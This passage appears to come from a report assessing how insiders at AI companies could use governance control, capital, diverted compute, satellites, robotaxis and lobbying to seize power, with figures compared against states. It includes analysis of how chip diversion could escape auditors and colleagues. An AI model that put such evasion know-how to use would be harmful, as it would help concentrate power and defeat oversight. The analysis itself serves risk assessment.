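Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) expected OpenAI to publish its own listing documents before Anthropic priced its shares. A listing alone would not give new shareholders any say over OpenAI's directors. To give them one, OpenAI would have to notify the attorneys general and then change the Foundation's rights.

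### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus provides for five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale to the public. Two of the other classes determine who controls the company.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds the single Class F share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. Each founder who remains at the company gets one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a simple majority decides, any four of the seven can direct it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, would need two more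 founders to agree.

The seven founders also owned about 1.7 billion Class A shares on September 30, 2026, including some stock options. That was a little under a tenth of the company, which was worth about $2 trillion at its opening price of $111.50 a share. If those shares had carried ten votes each, the founders would have had a share of the votes similar to their 50.1%. But Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold enough stock, whereas the founders' 50.1% doesn't depend on their economic stake and new shares can't dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

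However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, can elect and remove most of the directors because it holds the single Class T share. The founders help to elect only the remaining directors. The trust is supposed to have five independent trustees, with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

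When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that it had chosen the first trustees, but that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trust's consent, in case the arrangement turned out badly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. The founders' 50.1% of the votes isn't a supermajority, so they would need other shareholders' support. If the threshold were two-thirds, for example, they would need about a third of the remaining votes.

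The trust's independence is therefore strongest when the founders and employees disagree. If they were as united as OpenAI's staff in 2023, they might change the rules lawfully, without threatening to leave. But doing so would still involve a public fight among several thousand people, so it would not suit an executive who needed secrecy.

The founders also have some influence over the choice of directors. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on that committee.

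The trust will gain power as the founders leave. Once most of them have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups, whose members serve three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic says the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies, and nobody knows whether the trust would succeed if it tried to dismiss a popular founder.

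### Orders that no colleague can overrule

| Company | Who controls the votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk, with about 82% | Class B shareholders, in effect Musk himself |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with 60.8% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with 52.7% between them | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
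| Anthropic | The seven founders, with 50.1% on general matters | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| OpenAI | The Foundation, for the election of directors | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Microsoft | No single shareholder | The board |

Musk has the clearest command, because no colleague at SpaceX or xAI has the authority to dismiss him for giving a lawful order. Zuckerberg is close behind, since his directors could overrule him only until he replaced them. Page and Brin could make the final decisions at Alphabet, but only by acting together and through a board. Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Nadella all work for boards that can lawfully dismiss them, although Altman outlasted the board that tried to remove him.

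Controlling a company's board or shareholder vote doesn't make a crime legal, and employees who knowingly help to commit one can be prosecuted too. Regulators can also act against an executive when the board won't. In 2018 Musk settled a fraud case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, over his tweets about taking Tesla private. He had to give up the chairmanship for at least three years and pay $20 million, but he remained chief executive.

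Voting control doesn't make employees obey, either. Musk can dismiss an engineer who refuses to tamper with a model, but that engineer might talk, and Musk would still need another who was willing to do it and would keep quiet. If many people refused at once, he would have the legal right to run the company but too few people to run it, much like OpenAI's directors in 2023.

Control matters more for orders that are legal and look routine, such as reorganizing the safety team or granting the chief executive the unmonitored access that Forethought warns about. Employees would have little cause to refuse such an order or call a regulator. At Anthropic or OpenAI, a suspicious director could at least try to persuade the board to reverse it. SpaceX's directors could object, but they can't dismiss the person giving the order, who can dismiss most of them.

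## Financial accounts: capital, data centers and energy compared with states

Even an executive whom nobody can overrule needs money to carry out his decisions. The leading AI companies take in and spend sums usually associated with governments, so people often compare them with countries. Many of these comparisons are misleading because they either compare a company's market value with a country's yearly output or count money that the company already owes to someone else.

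### Capital spending and run rates

Capital spending, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, which for AI companies are mostly chips, servers and data centers. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of about $725 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Times. (Amazon trains models too, but it matters here mainly as a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it.) Amazon later raised its plan to $220 billion and Alphabet to $195–205 billion. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the planned total at $720–740 billion as of the end of October, after Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The four companies had already spent more than $515 billion of it by then.

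SpaceX expects to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. The 2027 figure deserves some caution because it is second-hand and would mean tripling spending in a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller, though how much smaller depends on the measure. In August, Reuters reported from one source that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's later accounts fit that report. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 30, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, a pace of about $67 billion a year. In September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion.

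OpenAI's later figures don't fit the Axios report. A run rate of $70 billion implies $17.5 billion a quarter, but OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter and it expects $13 billion in the fourth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). Perhaps Axios's sources counted contracts that had not yet produced revenue.

The two companies' figures also differ in reliability. Anthropic's come mostly from its prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Auditors review part-year figures rather than audit them, though, and a review is a lighter check. OpenAI's figures come from people who described its finances to reporters. Its audited accounts for 2025 also reached the public only through the press, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

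### Companies and states in one table

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That is a little less than Spain's GDP, but the comparison means very little because market value is an amount at one moment, while GDP is the value of what a country produces in a year. Alphabet's market value fell by nearly $500 billion in one day in October (The Business Times, 2026, *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*), but the company didn't lose any cash.

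A company's closest equivalent to GDP is value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, most of it bought from suppliers. That leaves roughly $7 billion for the six months, before subtracting other purchases.

The table below compares only yearly flows. Company revenue is third-quarter 2026 revenue multiplied by four, which overstates the 2026 total for a fast-growing company (OpenAI expects $35 billion for the full year). Alphabet's and Microsoft's quarterly revenue comes from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Government revenue is a rounded total for 2024. Military spending comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (2025), except Estonia's, which is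 a rounded NATO estimate.

| Yearly flow | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal revenue | 4,900 | 2024 |
| UK government revenue | about 1,400 | 2024 |
| US military spending | 997 | 2024 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta: capital spending | 720–740 | Company plans for 2026 |
| Alphabet: revenue | 510 | Third quarter × 4, unaudited |
| Polish government revenue | about 390 | 2024 |
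| Microsoft: revenue | 369 | Third quarter × 4, unaudited |
| Alphabet: capital spending | 195–205 | Company plan for 2026 |
| Microsoft: capital spending | 170 | Company plan for 2026 |
| Meta: capital spending | 135–145 | Company plan for 2026 |
| SpaceX: capital spending | 88 | Plan for 2026, second-hand press report |
| UK military spending | 82 | 2024 |
| Anthropic: revenue | 67 | Third quarter × 4, unaudited |
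| OpenAI: revenue | 40 | Third quarter × 4, unaudited, unnamed sources |
| Polish military spending | 38 | 2024 |
| Estonian government revenue | about 18 | 2024 |
| Estonian military spending | about 1.5 | 2024 |

Alphabet's capital spending is more than twice the UK's military spending, and OpenAI's revenue is about twice the Estonian government's. But all six companies are American, and the United States is the state their insiders would most likely confront. Alphabet's revenue is about a tenth of the US federal government's, and Anthropic's is less than 1.5%. Four of the world's largest companies together spend about three-quarters as much on capital projects as the United States spends on its military.

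Company revenue is also less secure than tax revenue. The law requires people to pay taxes, whereas Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company that turned against its own government might lose much of its revenue within weeks, while the government would still be collecting taxes.

### Colossus 2 and Estonia

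The largest AI data center in operation is SpaceX's Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts (MW), according to an estimate from September 2026 by the research organization Epoch AI. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the site ran at full power all year it would use:

946 MW × 8,760 hours = 8,286,960 megawatt-hours, or about 8.3 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, uses roughly 8 TWh of electricity a year.

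The result is an upper bound for a site of this capacity, because no data center runs at full power all the time. Chips draw less electricity when waiting for data or the next job, machines break down, and cooling takes less power in winter. At an average load of 80%, Colossus 2 would use about 6.6 TWh. The comparison covers only electricity, not the fuel Estonians burn in cars and boilers.

Electricity is cheap compared with what it powers. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, 8.3 TWh costs about $500 million, which is less than 1% of SpaceX's capital spending for 2026. Companies that can afford the chips can therefore afford the electricity, but they may have trouble getting it.

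### Who can withhold electricity

A data center that draws electricity from the public grid needs a connection that someone outside the company has to approve. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay its power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

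Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside that commission's authority, but state officials can hold up connections there too. In August 2026 they paused grid connections for data centers. A pause like this could leave a company that is still expanding with expensive chips sitting in a warehouse.

Texas can refuse to connect a data center, and it also has a way to disconnect newer ones that are already running. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires large users that connect after that year to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely in an emergency. The legislature meant this for power shortages, but the equipment would work just as well against a company that was attacking the state.

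Companies can reduce their dependence on the grid by generating their own electricity. xAI used gas turbines to get its first Colossus site in Memphis running quickly. But turbines need fuel, usually from a pipeline that someone else owns, and a government that knew about a plot to seize power could cut it off. The power company can't tell whether chips are serving customers or helping to plan a coup, so electricity passes the redirection test, but only while the plot stays secret.

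### Money the companies don't have free

Free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending, shows what is left over better than gross figures such as revenue and capital spending. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua. Amazon's alone was minus $33.5 billion, and Meta's was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

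These companies now borrow and sell shares to keep building. The four biggest spenders and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling equity and that SpaceX has made a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers.

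A company with negative free cash flow can still have a lot of money to spend. Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $9.1 billion, but it spent more than $50 billion on capital projects, so its operations must have brought in over $40 billion. Someone with full control of Alphabet could stop building and have that money within three months. But suppliers would lose their orders, investors would demand an explanation, and the company would gradually fall behind in computing power.

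OpenAI has less financial room because it expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, which would last a little over two years at that rate. Raising more has become harder. OpenAI wanted $20 billion from investors and had found about $15 billion. Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

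Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on capital projects, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. The November share offering was expected to raise another $79.4 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times), which would bring the total to about $200 billion.

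However, Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than this. Tully counted $630 billion of contracts for computing power, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. Other totals range from $518 billion to $807 billion, partly because the higher ones include spending that Anthropic may never have to make. Under its contract with Amazon, for example, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. Most of these payments are due over many years, so the commitments don't cancel out the $200 billion, but an executive who spent it on something else might later be unable to pay the suppliers.

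The commitments make it harder to divert cash but easier to divert computing power. Anthropic has to pay Amazon whether or not it uses the machines, so running a secret project on spare ones would add little or nothing to the bill.

### How much could an insider divert?

Auditors look mainly for errors large enough to matter to investors, and often start with a threshold of 5% of yearly pre-tax profit. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion after tax in the third quarter. At that pace, 5% of a year's profit is more than $5 billion, which is small beside the company's accounts as a whole but over three times Estonia's military spending. Alphabet's executives couldn't simply take this much, because the company also has controls on individual payments, and the staff of the US stock market regulator have warned that even a small misstatement can matter if it hides a crime.

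Colleagues are more likely than outside auditors to notice fraud. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips, mostly from employees, exposed 43% of the cases it studied and outside auditors only 3%. The study included only frauds that investigators had uncovered.

A founder under weak oversight can take a lot of money before anyone stops him. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, misused about $8 billion of customers' money before it collapsed in November 2022. FTX had nothing like the controls of Alphabet or Microsoft. Anthropic and SpaceX are somewhere in between. They are public, but a newly listed American company doesn't need an auditor's opinion on its internal controls until its second annual report.

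Diverting computing power wouldn't require a suspicious payment. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $22.4 billion a year at that pace. One percent of that, $224 million, would rent about 10,000 advanced chips for a year at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip. An auditor checks whether Anthropic owed its suppliers the money and paid it, but has little reason to ask what each chip was doing.

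Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool and devotes at least 66% of it to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A strange internal project would therefore be one of many internal projects. But customers want more computing power than Anthropic can supply, so the project would be using chips that other teams wanted. The people who allocate the chips would probably ask why a project needed 10,000 of them, though they might accept the answer that it was confidential.

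Elon Musk's diversion of Nvidia chips from Tesla is a well-documented case of an executive moving computing power at will. In June 2024 CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100 chips to his social media company X that were originally meant for Tesla, the carmaker he also runs. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. Nobody showed that this was illegal, and the purpose was ordinary business. Still, one man could redirect chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars away from a publicly traded company, and the public learned of it about half a year later from Nvidia's internal emails.

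Suppliers have more power over AI companies that rent computing capacity. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX run their own large data centers, although Microsoft also rents capacity. Most of the machines Anthropic uses are in other companies' buildings. Amazon has no votes or board seat at Anthropic, but it could shut down the machines it hosts. SpaceX could do the same with its own chips, which Anthropic has agreed to use through 2029 for up to $120.5 billion, according to UA.News. Anthropic's plan to install chips it leases itself would make it less dependent on these competitors, but other firms would still supply the land and power and run the buildings.

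Insiders can use their personal fortunes more freely than the company's money. The Anthropic founders' shares, including some stock options, were worth roughly $130 billion at early December prices, or nearly $19 billion each if they held equal amounts. This is accumulated wealth, and turning much of it into cash would take time. Executives of public companies must also report their share sales, usually within two business days. But once founders have the cash, they could spend it on anything from data centers to political campaigns without approval from a board or auditor.

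### What outsiders would have to raise

Five outsiders could easily agree on how to use their money, but they would first have to get it. Matching one percent of Anthropic's computing would cost them $224 million a year. Investors who provide that much normally want to see a product and a plan, and the group would struggle to show them its real plan. If it used the model to earn money from software or trading, it would need bank accounts, customers and tax records. Stealing the money might be faster, but it would give the police a reason to look for the group.

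Far more people could afford a smaller operation. At the same illustrative rent, 100 chips cost about $2.2 million a year. Five well-paid engineers might raise this from savings and loans, and it could be enough for work such as breaking into a single computer network. Lack of capital is a weak obstacle to a plan of that size, but a strong one to a plan that needs millions of AI workers.

A financial crash would probably widen the gap between insiders and outsiders. Chips might become cheap to rent, which would help outsiders, but the strongest companies could buy up the weaker ones. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned of this in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), comparing it to the aftermath of the railroad boom. The surviving companies would then own more of the data centers, leaving outsiders fewer independent companies to rent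 from.

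## Ownership records: satellites, robots, vehicles and social platforms

Outsiders can rent chips, but they can't rent control of a satellite network or a social platform with half a billion users. Some frontier AI companies own assets like these, or are run by someone who also runs a company that does. How much the assets help an insider depends on whether the AI company owns them or only shares a leader with the owner.

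If the AI laboratory and the asset belong to the same company, one chief executive can give orders to the staff of both. If the same person runs two separate companies, he can still direct both, but each has its own directors and shareholders, who can object or sue if he uses one company to benefit the other. A minority shareholder gets a share of the profits but usually has no right to give orders. A customer with a commercial contract receives a service, which the supplier can cut off.

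| Company | In the same company | Same person in charge | Minority stakes | Main contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | xAI, X, Starlink, rockets | Tesla | None of note | Rents computing power to Anthropic and Google |
| Alphabet | Android, YouTube, Waymo | None of note | Anthropic, SpaceX (bought in 2015) | Rents computing power from SpaceX |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, headsets | None of note | EssilorLuxottica | Makes smart glasses with EssilorLuxottica |
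| Amazon | Warehouses, delivery, satellites, Zoox robotaxis | None, though its founder owns Blue Origin | Anthropic | Supplies computing power to Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Windows, LinkedIn | None of note | OpenAI | Supplies computing power to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, a hardware team | None of note | None of note | Rents computing power |
| Anthropic | Claude | None of note | None of note | Rents computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX |

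### How xAI, X and SpaceX became one company

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. In 2025 he merged it with xAI in a $33 billion deal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. A Nevada filing lists SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company.

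The merger made it easier to move money into AI. xAI was burning roughly $1 billion a month and had almost no direct revenue. When it was a separate company, SpaceX had to invest in it openly, as it did with $2 billion, and SpaceX's other shareholders could ask what they were getting in return. AI is now part of SpaceX's own budget, and accounted for $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*).

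At the end of September, Starlink had about 11,100 satellites in orbit, served 13.6 million consumer subscribers and covered 174 countries or markets (Keith 2026, *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*). In a filing with the stock market regulator, SpaceX said it operated about 75% of the world's active maneuverable satellites as of March 31. An outside group could subscribe to Starlink, but it would need rockets, radio licenses and several years to copy the network.

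X had about 550 million users in March 2026, and 117 million people a month used Grok, according to Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI*. Musk has shown that he can direct X's staff for personal purposes. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that a post by President Biden had got more views than one of Musk's, and that about 80 engineers then worked at Musk's request to make his posts more prominent, which had nothing to do with the company's business.

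The platform's ad sales fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. Twitter earned $4.4 billion in 2022, about 90% of it from advertising, while X sold $1.8 billion of ads in 2025. How Musk ran the platform may not explain all of the decline. X still kept hundreds of millions of users, and SpaceX can afford the lost revenue.

### Tesla's separate board and shareholders

Tesla is not part of SpaceX. Musk runs both companies, but he owns only about 20% of Tesla, which has its own board. The two boards set up special committees to negotiate a merger. On December 3, 2026, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said that they had not reached an agreement and might never. Musk says he is staying out of the talks as a "conflicted party" (Financial Express, *SpaceX's AI boom pays off*, 2026), but SpaceX has said that any deal would need his approval (*Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*, 2026).

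Holders of a majority of Tesla's outstanding shares would also have to approve a merger. If Musk's own shares counted and he voted them in favor, he would need another 30% of all shares, or three-eighths of those he doesn't own. A merger would probably give Musk more voting power over the cars and robots than his Tesla shares do.

Tesla's board may not be much of an obstacle even now. According to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*, the California Public Employees' Retirement System, a large pension fund, voted against re-electing directors Denholm and JB Straubel because it thought they weren't independent enough of Musk. Both won re-election. Musk also redirected Tesla's Nvidia chips to X when the two companies had no plans to merge. Still, Tesla's shareholders can sue over a transaction like this, and a court would ask whether it was fair to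 them.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk turned on Starlink over Ukraine in 2022, after the Ukrainian government asked for help in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine has since received more than 50,000 terminals, according to Euronews' *SpaceX и Минобороны Украины блокируют доступ России к Starlink* (2026). Ukrainian troops use them to communicate and to operate drones.

In September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to occupied Crimea. Ukraine had sent drone boats carrying explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, thinking that coverage already reached Crimea. Musk refused because he thought the attack could cause a major war. He later said that US sanctions applied to Crimea and that he would have turned Starlink on if the president had ordered it. Walter Isaacson gave the best-known version of the story in his 2023 biography of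 Musk, where he wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson corrected this after Musk replied that Starlink had not been active there.

Musk therefore didn't turn off a service that Ukraine was using in Crimea, but he may have done so elsewhere that month. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that he had told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Deccan Herald carried the report as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery units struggled to aim, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). The outage also prevented Ukrainian troops from encircling Russian forces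 at the town of Beryslav, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*, which adds that SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson in November 2022. These accounts of the shutdown all depend on the same Reuters investigation, so they don't confirm one another.

Governments responded partly by paying for the service. The Pentagon announced in June 2023 that it would buy Starlink services for Ukraine, and Poland paid for many of the terminals. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, though he promised never to do so. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, answered that his country would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. The European Union had already ordered its own satellite network but didn't expect it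 to be in service until around 2030.

In February 2026 SpaceX blocked all Starlink terminals in Ukraine except those on a list drawn up by the Ukrainian government, to stop Russian forces from using the network. Russian forces had obtained terminals despite sanctions and put them on attack drones, which made the drones harder to jam. An adviser to Ukraine's defense minister claimed that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Russian military bloggers acknowledged a loss of connection, but one said that radios still worked. The block also left two Ukrainian combat positions without communications until their unit brought in another system.

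In October 2026 a dispute arose over Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. On October 14 Ukrainian advisers complained that SpaceX had restricted terminals at the front, which slowed the drones that relied on them, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). SpaceX restored service for fast-moving terminals that evening. Musk said that the decision wasn't SpaceX's to make, in a statement quoted in the title of Meduza's *‘Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.’* (2026). Unnamed sources then told Reuters that the order had come from the White House, and a senior official said that it hadn't come from the president, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Two weeks later, Khimich (2026), in *The untold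 story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, still didn't expect a quick solution.

In 2022, one owner's decision could affect a battle without any government's approval. By 2026, if Musk and the Reuters sources are right, officials in Washington controlled Starshield, the military version of Starlink. An insider who wanted to use Starshield against the US government would have to get around that control. Cutting off ordinary Starlink customers would be easier, but everyone would know within minutes. It would also hurt the US military less than it hurt Ukraine's, because American forces have their own communications satellites.

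### What a robotaxi fleet can do

Between January 22 and October 18, 2026, Tesla's robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles without a driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, which summarizes the company's own safety report. Tesla had 739 active vehicles in Texas, and Austin accounted for about two-thirds of the miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025.

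Tesla's fleet has grown since October, but it is hard to tell by how much. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, which are two-seat cars without steering wheels or pedals, in Texas, but riders had seen only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

The driverless cars operate mainly at low speeds in limited areas and don't use highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays an analysis by the website Electrek. In 43 federal crash reports on Tesla's robotaxis, the highest speed before a crash was 29 mph. At the December shareholder meeting, Musk said remote operators take control of Cybercabs that get stuck, according to Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* (2026). An insider who wanted to misuse the fleet might therefore need those operators to help, or at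 least not interfere.

The easiest way to use a robotaxi fleet in a power grab would be to stop the cars in the street. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled at intersections and blocked traffic. Someone who chose which intersections to block could cause more disruption and perhaps delay the police for a few hours. The cars' cameras could also record who goes where. But robotaxis can't arrest anyone, hold a building or defend themselves. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymo cars in June 2025. Regulators can also take a fleet off the road, as California did in October 2023 with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

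A malicious software update to customers' cars could affect many more vehicles. Tesla remotely updated the software in about 2 million American cars in a December 2023 recall. Unlike Cybercabs, these cars have brakes and a steering wheel that the driver can use.

### Optimus production and deployment

In October 2026 Tesla told shareholders that it had begun producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, on a line in Fremont, California, and that these were the first it had built to production standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla doesn't publish how many it has built or delivered, as the German investor article *Tesla Aktie* noted on the day of the shareholder meeting.

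Tesla's targets for robot production far exceed what it has achieved so far. It designed the Fremont line to make 1 million robots a year, or about 19,000 a week, and Musk wants to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. But he expects volume production to start only around the fourth quarter of 2027 and deliveries to outside customers around the end of that year, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla would therefore have to go from the start of volume production to full capacity within about three months. Musk has also missed earlier targets for self-driving cars.

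There is little evidence of what Optimus can do without human help. In December 2025 one fell over backward at a demonstration in Miami, and its hand movements led people to ask whether someone was controlling it remotely. Reliability is still a major problem. Nothing in the public record suggests that Optimus could guard a building, let alone replace the soldiers in Forethought's scenario. Tesla plans to use it first for dangerous and repetitive industrial work. That would matter for a power grab if it let a factory operate without workers who could refuse. Outsiders may not be far behind Tesla, because they could buy humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree, which already earns revenue from them.

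### Alphabet, Meta and Amazon

Alphabet has a much larger audience than X. Google counted more than 3 billion active Android devices in 2021, and over 2 billion people use YouTube each month. Samsung and other manufacturers make most Android phones, but they usually depend on Google's app store and services. Alphabet also owns most of Waymo, which has outside investors and provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026.

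Meta has no satellites or cars, but more than 3.5 billion people use at least one of its apps every day. It also has a growing business in smart glasses with cameras and an AI assistant. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025.

Amazon has the most robots. It deployed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, but most of them carry shelves or sort parcels in buildings designed for them, so they would be of little use elsewhere. Its satellite network, Amazon Leo, had only about 180 satellites at the end of 2025. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, personally owns the rocket company Blue Origin and *The Washington Post*, but he has less than a tenth of Amazon's shares. In October 2024 he stopped the newspaper from endorsing a presidential candidate, and the decision was not reversed even though more than 200,000 subscribers canceled.

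### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have no satellites, vehicle fleets or factories full of robots. OpenAI is still mainly a software business, though in 2025 it bought io, a hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive. An executive at either company who wanted physical assets for a power grab would have to buy them or persuade another company to help.

OpenAI, at least, does have wide distribution. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, well above the number of monthly users that SpaceX later reported for X.

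## Public disclosures: lobbying, campaign money and government contracts

Owning satellites or social platforms doesn't give anyone legal authority, so an insider would have to influence the officials who have it. AI companies already try to influence officials for ordinary business reasons. They lobby, their leaders fund election campaigns, and they sell to the government. US law requires reports on much of this activity, so it is easier to find out what the companies spent than what they gained from it.

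### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government report their spending to Congress every quarter. Most of the 2025 totals below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2026 totals add first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight (2026) to second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Amazon's totals are estimates based on two quarters: $4.6 million in the last quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026) and $4.4 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026).

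| Company | 2025, $ million | January–June 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | about 13 |
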